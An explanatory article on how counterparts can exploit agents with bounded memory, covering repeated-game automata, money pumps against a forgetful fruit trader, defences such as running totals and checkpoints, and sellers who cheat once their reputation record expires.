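# Exploiting agents with limited memory through cycles longer than they can recall

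## Bounded memory and exploitative cycles explained

An agent has bounded memory when its decisions can depend on only a limited record of its past, such as the last few events or a summary of fixed size. A counterpart, called the exploiter, can sometimes profit steadily from that limit by following a pattern longer than the agent can recall. Game theorists have studied the problem since the late 1970s, mainly for players who play the same game repeatedly. It also arises for software agents built on language models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once.

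In the simplest case, suppose a fruit trader will pay one cent each time to swap an apple for a banana, a banana for a cherry, or a cherry for an apple, and remembers only her last two trades. An exploiter offers her the three swaps in turn. When she gets the apple back, she has forgotten the trade in which she gave it up, so she cannot tell from memory that she is back where she began and three cents poorer. After a hundred loops she has lost three dollars. The exploiter needs no memory, because he can choose the next swap by looking at the fruit she is holding. Economists and philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

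### Repeated games and strategies

In a repeated game, the same players play one fixed game round after round, and after each round everyone learns what the others did. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) uses a version in which two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect.

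A strategy is a complete plan that names an action for every possible history of play. The number of possible strategies grows very fast with the number of rounds. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that writing down this number for a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. No computer could carry out most of these strategies. Theorists therefore study players who must choose among strategies that need little memory, and they define "little" in two main ways.

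### Windows and machines

An agent with bounded recall, or a window of length k, looks only at the moves both sides made in the last k rounds. If two histories agree on those rounds, the agent does the same thing after both, even if they differ earlier. Because there are fewer than k past rounds at the start of play, the formal definition in *Should I Remember More Than You?* (Levínský, Neyman and Zelený) gives the agent an invented initial memory of length k.

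A finite automaton, or machine, has a fixed number of states, called its size, and begins in one of them. Each state specifies an action, and a transition rule gives the next state for every move the opponent might make. The examples in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) include two machines that need only two states each. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever.

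| Strategy | State | Action | Next state after C | Next state after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Friendly (start) | C | Friendly | Hostile |
| Tit for tat | Hostile | D | Friendly | Hostile |
| Grim trigger | Friendly (start) | C | Friendly | Punishing |
| Grim trigger | Punishing | D | Punishing | Punishing |

*Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) traces both models to a survey of repeated games that Robert Aumann published in 1981. The survey began as material for a one-day workshop on 10 August 1978, according to the bibliographical note to a later version, *Repeated Games* (1985). Marschak and McGuire also suggested automata as a model of limited rationality, in unpublished notes that Rubinstein mentions.

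A machine can always carry out a rule that depends only on a window of recent rounds. Let A be the set of joint actions, or pairs of moves, possible in one round. A window of k rounds can then have |A|^k different contents, and Neyman gives the machine one state for each. After every round, the machine drops the oldest pair of moves from the window, adds the newest, and moves to the matching state. The prisoner's dilemma has four joint actions, so a window of 3 rounds needs at most 64 states and a window of 10 rounds at most 1,048,576. Some rules need far fewer; tit for tat looks back one round and needs two states instead of four. Still, window length and number of states are on very different scales, because doubling the window length squares the number of states in this construction.

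The reverse conversion, from a finite automaton to a window of recent moves, can fail, and how simple an automaton can be and still fail to convert depends on which moves the window includes. In *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989), each player recalls only the opponent's moves. Once the opponent has cooperated for k rounds, an agent with a k-round window sees exactly what it would see if the opponent had always cooperated. Grim trigger has only two states, but it must keep defecting for ever after a single defection by the opponent, so no opponent-only window of any finite length can implement it.

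An agent whose memory window includes its own moves can keep punishing a defection after that defection has left the window. It defects whenever either side defected in the last round, so each punishment triggers the next. Aumann and Sorin regard windows of this kind as essentially the same as machines, because an agent can store information in its own moves. But those moves must also earn payoffs, and Bavly and Peretz point out that the opponent can read the stored information too.

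It also does not cover every strategy. Ben-Porath describes one that cooperates at first and treats a defection in round one differently from any later defection. If the opponent defects in round one, the agent punishes for ever. If the opponent first defects later, the agent punishes only until the opponent cooperates again. Once the opponent has defected for more than k rounds in a row, the window shows only mutual defection, whether the first defection came in round one or later. When the opponent next cooperates, the agent must forgive only if the first defection came later. No window of fixed length can always distinguish the two cases, even if it includes the agent's own moves. A tiny machine can play this strategy. Ben-Porath puts its size at three states, although a direct count gives four: the opening round, ordinary cooperation, temporary punishment and permanent punishment. A machine's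 state can record one old fact and nothing recent, whereas a window always holds the last k rounds.

Levínský and colleagues treat both models as cases in which the agent maps its whole history to a summary and acts on the summary alone. They call the mapping recursive if the agent can work out its new summary from the old one and the latest round, as it can in both the window and machine models. They prove that against a fixed rule of this kind, some best reply is deterministic and uses the same summary. An exploiter who already knows an agent's window-k rule therefore gains nothing from a window longer than k. Extra memory can still help an exploiter find out which rule the agent is following.

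### Why play ends in a cycle

When a machine with n states plays against a machine with m states, the current pair of states determines both players' actions and the next pair of states. Only n × m pairs exist, so some pair must recur within n × m + 1 rounds, and from there play repeats exactly. Rubinstein calls the rounds before the repetition the introductory part and the repeating stretch the cycle, which is at most n × m rounds long.

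Suppose tit for tat plays a copy of itself that starts in the hostile state. In round one, the first machine cooperates and the second defects. Each then copies the other's last move, so they swap roles every round. The cycle has length 2, within the limit of 2 × 2 = 4. With the payoffs above, each machine averages 2 per round, while two ordinary copies of tit for tat would each average 3.

The long-run average depends only on the cycle. An agent that loses heavily before the cycle begins and then breaks even has an average loss of zero, while an agent that loses one cent per cycle keeps losing for as long as play lasts. The bound also implies that an exploiter needs at least L/n states to hold an n-state agent in a cycle of length L.

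When the players remember fixed windows of recent rounds, the limit on cycle length is tighter than the product. If the longer window has length K, the last K rounds determine everything that follows, so the cycle has at most |A|^K rounds. This limit is still much larger than K. For example, two prisoner's dilemma players who each remember three rounds can follow a cycle of 64 rounds. An exploiter can thus lead an agent through a pattern longer than the agent can recall, even if the exploiter can't recall the whole pattern either.

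### What a predictable agent can secure

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Matching pennies is a simple example. Each player shows heads or tails; the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

Suppose the agent shows heads with probability p. If the exploiter always shows heads, the agent earns 2p − 1 on average, and if the exploiter always shows tails, the agent earns 1 − 2p. An exploiter who knows p picks whichever is worse for the agent, leaving the agent with −|2p − 1|. The agent does best by setting p to one half, which earns it 0. This is the value of the one-round game, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee by randomising.

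The pure-strategy guarantee is the highest payoff an agent can secure against an exploiter that predicts its every move. It equals max over a of min over b of h(a, b), where a is the agent's action, b the exploiter's and h the agent's payoff. In matching pennies it is −1, because an exploiter that predicts the agent's choice shows the opposite. An agent that picks each side at random with equal probability secures an average of 0, so unpredictability is worth 1 per round. In some other games unpredictability adds nothing, for example when one action is best for the agent whatever the exploiter does, because predicting that action doesn't help the exploiter.

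Randomising can mean two things, and the results depend on which one a model allows. With initial randomisation, the agent draws one deterministic strategy at random before play begins and then follows it without randomising again. Bavly and Peretz define their players this way. In matching pennies, a window of one round has four possible contents, so there are 2^4 = 16 rules to draw from, not counting the choice of initial memory. A window of two rounds allows 65,536, and the number is finite for any fixed window. An exploiter who works out which rule the agent drew can predict all its later moves, and the agent's average payoff then falls towards −1. Ben-Porath's and Lehrer's theorems concern how much memory the exploiter needs to do this.

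With fresh randomisation the agent draws a new random action in every round, so even a machine with a single state can secure the value of matching pennies against any opponent by tossing a fair coin each time. Neyman shows that no random choice among finite deterministic machines reproduces such play. If the opponent always makes the same move, any finite deterministic machine eventually falls into a cycle, while an endless run of coin tosses almost surely never does. Neyman therefore calls the zero-sum theory with fresh randomisation trivial. The hard questions concern agents that must fix their plan in advance, as a program without a source of random numbers does.

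### Four ways a memory limit can hurt

The fruit trader fails to notice her loss because each swap looks good to her, and the loss shows only when the whole cycle is added up. She could detect it without remembering more swaps if she kept a running total of what she has paid.

An agent that sees only its opponent's last k moves also forgets old defections, so it cannot tell an exploiter who cheated k + 1 rounds ago from one who never cheated. This does not by itself make cheating profitable. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose an agent cooperates only if the opponent's last three moves were all cooperative. A single defection earns the exploiter 4, but to clear its record it must then cooperate through three rounds of punishment at 0 each. It averages 1 per round, against 3 from steady cooperation. The memory limit hurts the agent only where the exploiter can clear its record at little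 loss, and the agent can prevent this by permanently recording a single defection, as grim trigger does with its second state.

Some patterns are too long for the agent to predict. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2018) gives the example of prices that repeat the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1. A buyer who goes by the last two prices always knows the next one. A buyer who goes by the last price alone sees a 0 followed by another 0 half the time and by a 1 the other half, so can do no better than expect the average. Even with perfect accounts, the second buyer may still pay the higher price.

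In the remaining case, the exploiter uses a pattern in the agent's own behaviour. An agent that plays matching pennies by showing the opposite of its own last coin produces heads, tails, heads, tails, and an exploiter who has spotted this wins every round. More memory lets the agent follow a longer and less obvious sequence. Tossing the coin afresh each round protects the agent completely and requires no memory. The fruit trader, however, would still lose her cents, only more slowly, if she tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each swap.

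## A trader with circular preferences who remembers only its last few trades

The fruit trader's preferences are circular: she prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana and an apple to a cherry, so she pays for each swap. If she starts with an apple and 10 cents, one loop at 1 cent a swap leaves her with an apple and 7 cents, and she is as willing to buy the banana as before.

Seemingly sensible reasoning can lead people to circular preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, opens with a version of the first money-pump example, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes introduced in 1955 and credited to Norman Dalkey. In it, a dean can offer a job candidate a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate chooses by prestige when two salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart. He therefore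 prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate is back to his original contract and has lost $60.

### Whether a trader who notices can refuse

Frederic Schick objected in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986) that a trader who foresees the coming offers can stop the pump by refusing one. Gustafsson also cites him for a related point about how finely the trader describes her options. The fruit trader may prefer an apple to a cherry in general, yet prefer the cherry to an apple she could have kept without paying. She needs to know the coming offers to look ahead, but she only needs to remember having had the apple to refuse to buy it back.

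*Against Dutch Book Arguments*, a 2016 blog post, turns the backward-looking version into a rule that a trader who notices someone exploiting her in this way should stop trading in the goods concerned. A trader who follows the rule can have circular preferences between pairs of goods and never complete a circle in her actual trades. Cubitt and Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001) reaches a compatible conclusion in a formal framework. It defines invulnerability to money pumps, adds a requirement called maximal opportunism, and shows that behaviour can meet both while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. Avoiding the pump therefore doesn't show that a trader's preferences are consistent. Getting back to a consistent ordering of the options requires two further conditions.

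Gustafsson accepts that the three-swap pump fails against a trader who knows all three offers in advance, because she buys the banana and stops there. He proposes instead the Upfront Money Pump, a series of offers that takes the payment first. Adapted to the fruit trader, it begins with an offer to let her keep her apple for 1 cent and go home. If she declines, the exploiter offers a free swap of her apple for a cherry, and if she declines that too, a free swap of her apple for a banana. She reasons backwards. She would accept the banana at the end, because she prefers it to the apple. She would therefore take the cherry one step earlier, because she prefers it to the banana. Her choice at the start is then between keeping the apple for 1 cent and ending up with the cherry, and she pays because she prefers the apple even at that price. If her preferences stay the same when a penny is added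 to every option, Gustafsson can extend the series until she pays over $1,000,000 to keep what she already has.

A trader who refuses to pay for goods she has held before loses no money to this pump. But she is left with the cherry, when she would rather have paid the cent and ended up with the apple.

Gustafsson's other objection is to the use of memory itself. Once the trader holds the cherry, she has lost her chance to keep the apple for nothing, whatever she does next. He treats this loss as a sunk cost and argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been pumped. He relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on the LessWrong forum, objects that this amounts to assuming an agent without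 memory. That slightly overstates the principle, since Gustafsson's agent may remember everything, but her memories don't count as reasons. One reply is that adding memory only avoids the issue of whether a preference ordering is a useful way to describe an agent that tries to achieve things.

The sunk-cost objection is persuasive for the agent Gustafsson describes, who knows every offer she will ever get and so can learn nothing about the future from her past. The fruit trader doesn't know whether the exploiter will be back. If she remembers that she has just paid 2 cents and is about to buy back her own apple, she has evidence that more loops will follow. The cents she would pay in those loops are not sunk, because she can still save them by refusing.

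The two sides also want to establish different things. In *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) require that the exploiter know nothing the agent doesn't, because losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. Gustafsson adds that a trader who must revise her preferences to escape has conceded that something was wrong with them. He also sees no problem for his argument in the empirical finding that people don't let anyone pump them continuously. These arguments concern whether circular preferences are rational. A forgetful trader may not be irrational by this test, because the exploiter knows things she has forgotten, but she can still go broke. The practical question for her is how much she must remember for the refusal to work.

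### How many swaps she must remember

Suppose the trader remembers her last k swaps, including the fruit she gave up, the fruit she received and the money she had at each one. She refuses any swap that would return her to a fruit she remembers holding when she had more money. The bounds below are derived from this rule and are not published theorems.

In a cycle of n swaps, the last swap returns the fruit she gave up in the first. When the exploiter offers that last swap, the first is n − 1 swaps back, so the guard works if k is at least n − 1. If k is smaller, she has forgotten the first swap and accepts. As the cycle repeats, each swap returns a fruit she gave up equally far back, so she keeps accepting as long as the exploiter keeps offering.

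With three fruits, remembering two swaps is enough for the trader to notice the loop, but only if she checks before she trades. When the exploiter offers the apple, she remembers swapping apple for banana and banana for cherry. Once she accepts, she remembers only swapping banana for cherry and cherry for apple, so she no longer knows that she gave up an apple. A trader who checks only after each trade needs to remember n swaps to notice a loop of n goods.

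The guard does not recover the money she has already paid. With three fruits, she stops with a cherry and 8 cents, having paid 2 cents to end up with a fruit she likes less than her first apple. With n fruits, she loses n − 1 cents. The guard may also make her refuse good trades. Someone who sells a winter coat in spring and buys it back in autumn for slightly more has not necessarily made a mistake, but the guard would stop the purchase.

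### Stretching the cycle

The exploiter's most profitable way around a short memory is to use a cycle with more goods. If the trader remembers her last k swaps, he needs a preference cycle of at least k + 2 swaps, and he then collects 1 cent on every swap. The limit is the length of her longest preference cycle, counting only cycles that visit no good twice. If that cycle has n goods, a memory of n − 1 swaps stops him, even if he switches between cycles. To keep trading past the guard forever, he would have to make any n + 1 successive holdings all different. She must eventually return to some good, and the first stretch between two holdings of the same good would be a preference cycle of at least n + 1 goods, which is longer than her longest.

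Ordinary preferences can produce long cycles. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in each case prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. If the exploiter uses small spoonfuls instead of lumps, he can trade her through many cups, each with a little less sugar than the last, and then return her to the sweetest cup in one swap. But a smaller reduction in sugar is presumably worth less to her. If she would pay 2 cents in total to go from the sweetest cup to the least sweet, dividing the reduction into a hundred equal steps earns the exploiter a fiftieth of a cent per step. The longer cycle lets him exploit a trader with a longer memory, but it doesn't increase his earnings per loop.

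He can also exploit a mismatch between what she remembers and what she prefers. Suppose her guard checks only for exact matches, and he returns a slightly smaller apple that she values just as much. She finds no such apple in her memory and buys it. Gustafsson's rule for decision problems treats two outcomes as the same exactly when a rational agent must be indifferent between them. The guard must similarly treat goods as the same when the trader values them equally.

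If the preference cycle is short, the exploiter can put neutral events, such as greetings, questions and price lists, between the swaps. This works when the trader's memory holds the last k events of any kind, not only swaps. If p neutral events follow each swap, the first swap is (n − 1)(p + 1) events back when the exploiter offers the last one, so the guard works only if k is at least that number.

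Padding costs the exploiter income even when it is free. Let c be his cost for each neutral event, in cents. Each swap then earns him 1 − cp cents and takes up p + 1 events, so his gain per event is

(1 − cp) / (p + 1).

For the three fruits, the table gives the smallest equal padding that defeats each window.

| Window k, in events | Neutral events after each swap | Events per loop | Gain per event, free padding (cents) | Gain per event, padding at 0.01 cent each (cents) |
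|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 5 | 18 | 0.167 | 0.158 |
| 100 | 50 | 153 | 0.0196 | 0.0098 |
| 199 | 99 | 300 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,503 | 0.0020 | −0.0080 |

With free padding, the gain per event falls roughly as 2/k and never reaches zero. If each neutral event costs c cents, the exploiter breaks even at 1/c neutral events per swap. At a hundredth of a cent per neutral event, he can profit only from windows of up to 199 events. He also needs some memory to count the neutral events, though counting to 50 takes only six bits. He must know roughly how long the trader's window is. He can learn this by trial and error, because she refuses a swap if he has padded too little, and padding too much only reduces his earnings.

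Refused offers can serve as padding too. Suppose the trader remembers ten events, has gone from apple to banana to cherry, and refuses to buy the apple back. If each refusal takes up a place in her memory, the exploiter only has to repeat the offer. After nine refusals her first swap has dropped out, and she accepts the tenth offer. She can prevent this by treating a remembered refusal as a reason to refuse again. Each repeated offer then gives her a new refusal to remember, so the exploiter has to fill her memory with other events.

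If the trader forgets each swap after a fixed time, the exploiter can wait. If she forgets after 30 days, for example, more than 30 days must pass between her giving up the apple and buying it back. With three fruits, that means a little over 15 days between swaps, which earns him about 24 cents a year. The delay limits his earnings from one trader, but he can exploit a thousand such traders over the same period. If she instead remembers a fixed number of recent events, waiting works only if she deals with other people in the meantime. Those dealings push the earlier swaps out of her memory at no cost to the exploiter.

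### A running total with a cap

A running total of her payments protects the trader only if she acts on it. If she stops trading when the total reaches 100 cents, she can lose no more than that to any pattern, however long or padded. The total has 101 possible values, which fit in seven bits. She must add up her payments for swaps rather than check how much money she has, because wages or other income would hide the loss.

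A cap on the trader's total payments also limits her honest trading. If she pays 1 cent for a banana she is glad to keep, she has lost nothing by her own standards, but her total rises just as it would in a money pump. After a hundred such purchases, she reaches a 100-cent cap and has to stop. If she resets the total each month, an exploiter can take up to 100 cents a month. If she keeps a separate total for each counterpart, he can return under another name.

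Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, offer a way to separate waste from ordinary spending. In their example, a consumer buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when the prices are 1 and 2. Later she buys two of the first and one of the second when the prices are 2 and 1. She spends 5 each time. An arbitrageur can buy each bundle for 4 in the other period and sell it to her for 5, making 2 in all. Lanier and colleagues prove that the most an arbitrageur can extract this way equals the least the consumer can have overpaid. They measure overpayment as the difference between her spending and the lowest cost of reaching the same total satisfaction, using the well-behaved utility function that makes this difference smallest.

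The consumer can compute this amount without remembering the order of her purchases, because the formula uses only her total spending, how often each price list occurred and how often she bought each bundle. If there are few price lists and few bundles, she could keep a small set of counters and learn how much of her spending was wasted. Similarly, Lanier and colleagues find that, in their long-run model, an arbitrageur who knows only how often prices and bundles occur does as well per period as one who foresees the exact sequence. But the consumer can measure her waste only after she has spent the money, so she would still need a rule for when to stop.

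The fruit trader, who pays for every swap, can keep a cruder record that needs no arithmetic. She ticks each good when she gives it up and never buys a ticked good again. With N goods, this takes N bits and limits her to at most N − 1 swaps. The rule blocks every money pump, since a pump must return her to a good she has held. However, it also stops her from ever buying anything back, even if she gave it up years ago for good reasons.

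### One checkpoint, replaced at doubling intervals

The trader needs less memory if the exploiter repeats a fixed cycle of swaps. In 1980, Richard Brent published a method for finding repetition in a computed sequence while storing only one earlier item. A trader adapting this method remembers one earlier holding, the checkpoint, and refuses any paid swap that would return her to it. She replaces the checkpoint with her current holding after one swap, then after two more, then four more, then eight, and so on.

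With the three fruits, her checkpoint is first the apple she starts with, then the banana she gets in her first swap. Two swaps later she holds an apple again, but she doesn't notice that she has completed the cycle because she no longer remembers the first apple. She makes this second apple her checkpoint for the next four swaps. The exploiter sells her a banana and then a cherry, but she refuses when he offers an apple. She has lost 5 cents over five swaps, compared with 2 cents under the guard with a two-swap memory.

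The same reasoning covers a fixed cycle of any length n. She catches the exploiter during the first interval that is at least n swaps long. If M is the smallest power of two that is at least n, that interval begins after M − 1 swaps. She accepts n − 1 more before she refuses, so she loses M + n − 2 cents, which is at most 3n − 4. For a cycle of 100 goods, M is 128 and she loses 226 cents. Padding doesn't help the exploiter, because she counts only swaps. Repeating a refused offer doesn't help either, because a refusal doesn't move the checkpoint.

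The checkpoint saves a lot of memory. With 1,000 goods, naming one takes about ten bits, so a window of 999 swaps takes nearly 10,000 bits even if she records only what she gave up. A tick against each good takes 1,000 bits. The checkpoint takes about 24 bits: ten for the good, ten to count swaps since she last replaced the checkpoint, and four for the length of the current interval. She can stop doubling the interval once it is at least as long as the number of goods, because no cycle that visits each good at most once can be longer than that.

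Brent's method assumes that each item in a sequence completely determines the next, so that one repeat proves the whole sequence is cycling. This assumption fails in trading because an exploiter can change which trades he offers. Suppose the trader also has circular preferences among three more fruits: she prefers an elderberry to a date, a fig to an elderberry and a date to a fig. Suppose she also prefers a date to a cherry and an apple to a fig, so he can move her between the two groups. While her checkpoint is an apple, banana or cherry, he moves her to the second group and takes her round it. When she replaces the checkpoint with a date, elderberry or fig, he moves her back and takes her round the first.

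The trader never meets her checkpoint, so she pays 1 cent on every swap forever. The doubling intervals make the exploiter's work easier because he has to cross over less and less often. He must either know her preferences and count her swaps, or learn from a refusal which fruit she has stored. A memory of five swaps would stop him, because with only six fruits, any seven successive holdings must include a repeat. Seven more bits of memory, used to keep a running total of her payments, would also stop him. A trader who keeps both the checkpoint and a 100-cent cap loses at most 3n − 4 cents to an exploiter who sticks to one cycle of n goods, and at most 100 cents to any other exploiter.

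## A seller who cheats once its record has expired

Unlike the fruit trader, who forgets her own trades, buyers in a market often can't see what a seller did to earlier buyers. Suppose every buyer can look up a seller's last k periods and refuses to buy if he cheated in any of them. Together the buyers act as one agent with a window of length k, even if each of them buys only once. The seller, as the exploiter, can wait until his cheating has left the record and then cheat again, but he gives up sales while he waits.

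### How long the record must last

An honest seller earns r per period. A seller who cheats earns an extra g in that period, then nothing for k periods, because every buyer who looks him up sees the bad deal. If he cheats again as soon as his record is clean, the pattern repeats every k + 1 periods, and on average he earns

(r + g) / (k + 1).

This is more than r exactly when g > kr, meaning that the gain from cheating once exceeds the honest profit he gives up while he waits. In the table, r = 1 and g = 5.

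| Record length k | Earnings per cycle | Periods per cycle | Average from cheating | Average from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

When the record covers four periods, every buyer who deals with this seller first checks his record and finds it clean, but still gets a bad deal. These buyers would do better never to buy from him.

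The condition treats later profits as worth as much as present ones. If the seller values a payoff one period away at δ times a payoff today, where δ is less than 1, he cheats when g is greater than r(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ). At δ = 0.9, deterring the seller in the table takes a record of eight periods rather than five. At δ = 0.8, the sum never exceeds 4, so even a permanent record wouldn't stop him from cheating for a gain of 5. The length of the record also doesn't matter if he can open a new account under another name for a fee f. He can then cheat and re-register every period, which earns him more than honesty whenever g is greater than f.

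If the seller can't change his name, the buyers have simple ways to protect themselves. They can look at his last k deals instead of his last k periods. A seller whom everyone refuses makes no deals, so his bad deal stays on his record unless he arranges k sham sales with friends. They can also count how often he has cheated and double the length of the refusal each time, from one period to two, four and eight. With r = 1 and g = 5, his first three bad deals are profitable, but a fourth would cost him 8 in lost profit for a gain of 5. The buyers need to store only the count and the time left in the current refusal.

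### The best plan as a loop through the buyers' memories

An exploiter who knows an agent's deterministic rule can find his best plan by drawing a graph. Each node is a memory the agent might have. For each move he could make from a node, he draws an arrow to the memory the agent would have next and labels the arrow with his payoff. His plan is then a walk along the arrows.

Only the seller's remaining wait for a clean record matters to the buyers, so k + 1 nodes are enough. One node represents a clean record, and the others represent waits of 1 to k periods. An arrow worth r leads from the clean node back to itself, and an arrow worth r + g leads from the clean node to the node for a wait of k periods. From there, arrows worth 0 lead through each shorter wait in turn to the clean node.

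In any such graph, at least one of the best long-run plans is a simple cycle, which visits no memory twice before it returns to its start. If a loop visits the same memory twice, the exploiter can cut it into two shorter loops. The loop's average payoff lies between the averages of the two parts, so he earns at least as much on average by repeating the better part alone. He can keep cutting until no memory repeats, which leaves a cycle no longer than the number of memories. That number is at most |A|^k for a window of k rounds, or n for a machine with n states. The seller's graph has only two simple cycles, the honest one of length 1 and the cheating one of length k + 1. Mixing honest periods between his bad deals therefore can't earn him more on average than the better of these two cycles, and comparing g with kr shows which one that is.

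In 1978, Richard Karp published a way to find the best average without listing the cycles, whose number can be enormous. Suppose the graph has n nodes, all within reach of the starting one. For each node v and each j from 0 to n, let F_j(v) be the most that a walk of exactly j arrows from the start to v can earn. The best average is

max over v of min over j < n of [F_n(v) − F_j(v)] / (n − j),

leaving out walks that don't exist. Take the seller with r = 1, g = 5 and a four-period record. His graph has five nodes. Starting and ending with a clean record, he can earn at most 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in walks of zero to four periods, and 6 in five periods. The five ratios are 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 3/2 and 2, of which the smallest is 1.2. Every other node gives 1, so the best average is 1.2, as in the table.

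The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of arrows. A ten-round window in the prisoner's dilemma has about a million possible contents, each a node with two arrows leaving it, so the method takes roughly two trillion steps. The exploiter can avoid most of these steps when the agent's rule ignores much of what the window holds, as the buyers' rule does.

Levínský and colleagues use a similar construction, which also covers agents who randomise, to prove that an exploiter who knows the agent's rule needs no more memory than the agent. They treat the agent's memories as the states of a Markov decision process, a one-person problem in which the current state and the chosen action determine the expected payoff and the odds of each next state. Theorems by Blackwell and Derman then give the exploiter's best plan. If the agent has finitely many possible memories,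 a single plan maximises the long-run average payoff and is also best for every sufficiently patient exploiter. Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that, in the prisoner's dilemma too, extra memory gives no advantage against a short-memory opponent. The Max Planck Society's *Players Can Succeed with Less Memory in Game Settings* (2025) mentions their result.

The theorem requires that the agent's old memory and the latest round determine its new memory, and Levínský and colleagues give an example of what happens otherwise. An exploiter earns 1 each time the agent makes a certain move, which it makes only when its memory reads B. The memory reads B after round one if the exploiter played 1 in that round, and after round three if he played 2 in that round. Otherwise it reads C. An exploiter who counts rounds can play 1 in round one and 2 in round three, earning 2 in total. One who goes by the agent's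 memory alone earns only 1 on average, because the memory reads C before both rounds and he can't tell them apart. The same can happen with an agent whose memory window varies in length, if the window sometimes grows by more than one round at a time, because the agent then recovers events it had lost.

### Buyers who expect to be cheated

So far the buyers have followed a fixed rule, even when a clean record guarantees a bad deal. Economists who study reputation ask what happens when buyers understand the seller's incentives. In their usual model, one long-lived seller meets a sequence of buyers who each act once. The seller may be a commitment type, who always behaves honestly, or an opportunistic type, who maximises profit. The seller's reputation is the probability buyers assign to the seller being the commitment type. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing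 only their own.

*Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2011) studies customers who must pay to see a firm's past behaviour and choose how far back to look. An opportunistic firm behaves well until even the customers who look back furthest can't see its last bad deal. It then cheats the customers who trust it most, and starts again. The working paper of the same title (Liu, 2006) shows that every equilibrium has this cycle in a wide class of these games, and that customers randomise how much of the record they buy. Cheating is hard to eliminate in such a market because if no firm ever cheated, no customer would pay to check, and an opportunistic firm could cheat unseen.

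Cycles also arise when the record is free but short. In *Limited Records and Reputation* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2009), each buyer sees the long-lived player's actions in the last K periods. The paper finds that players behave very differently than they would with complete records, and it derives a minimum payoff for the long-lived player that holds at every moment, not only at the start. In the 2014 version of the model, the long-lived player uses up and restores his reputation in every equilibrium.

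A buyer who sees an old bad deal in such a model knows that the seller is opportunistic. She may still trade with him, because a seller who is close to a clean record has more to lose by cheating again. Trust therefore rises as the bad deal nears the end of the record, even though everyone who can see it knows he is opportunistic. Later buyers bear the loss, because they see a clean record and can't tell him from an honest seller. Economists call this pattern a reputation bubble.

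### When a longer record protects buyers less

Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, changes two assumptions and finds that these cycles disappear. His seller either customises an order or ships standard goods, and the buyer either keeps the whole order or returns part of it. Customising costs the seller more than shipping standard goods, and the difference is larger if the buyer returns part of the order, because customised goods are worth less to anyone else. Honesty, which here means customising, therefore costs the seller least when the buyer is trusting, whereas in the 2014 model of Liu and Skrzypacz the seller gains most from cheating a trusting buyer. Pei's buyers also see only how many times the seller took each action in the last K periods, not the sequence of those actions. Pei compares this with the online marketplaces TMall, which shows store ratings for the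 last two weeks, and eBay, which counts positive and negative reviews over the last few months.

In every equilibrium of this game, a patient seller earns at least nearly what he would earn by customising every order for trusting buyers, even if each buyer sees only one past period. Pei's proof rests on what he calls the no-back-loop property, which says that the seller never gains by spoiling a clean record and later restoring it. Suppose a seller did both. At some point his record would contain one old bad deal, which would drop out after one more honest period. Whether he starts from this record or a clean one, honesty leads to a clean record and cheating leads to a record whose only bad deal is the newest. The future is the same in both cases, so only the current buyer's behaviour can explain why he cheats with the clean record and is honest with the other. Honesty reduces his profit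 less when buyers trust him, so they must trust him at least as much with the one old bad deal as with none.

In that case the seller has no reason to restore a clean record. He could cheat each time the old bad deal is about to drop out of his record, and later buyers would trust him just as much, because they can't see when in the record the bad deal happened. Pei proves that some plan of this kind always earns more than restoring the clean record.

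The property rules out loops that pass through the clean record, but a seller can still follow a loop in which his record always contains one bad deal. Suppose buyers expect him to cheat once every K periods. If a buyer sees one bad deal in the last K periods and doesn't know how long the seller has been trading, she puts the chance of a bad deal today at about 1/K. She keeps the order if the chance of an honest deal is at least x, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on her payoffs. She therefore keeps it when K is at least 1/(1 − x), so the seller can cheat on schedule without losing anything.

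With x = 0.8, a sufficiently patient seller behaves honestly in almost every period in every equilibrium if the record covers four or fewer periods. If it covers five or more, there is an equilibrium in which he cheats regularly. A buyer who keeps an order earns 1 if it is customised and −x if it is standard, so one bad deal in five lowers buyers' average from 1 to 0.64. With one bad deal in nine, the average is 0.80. With a ten-period record, he can make two bad deals in ten, and the average falls back to 0.64.

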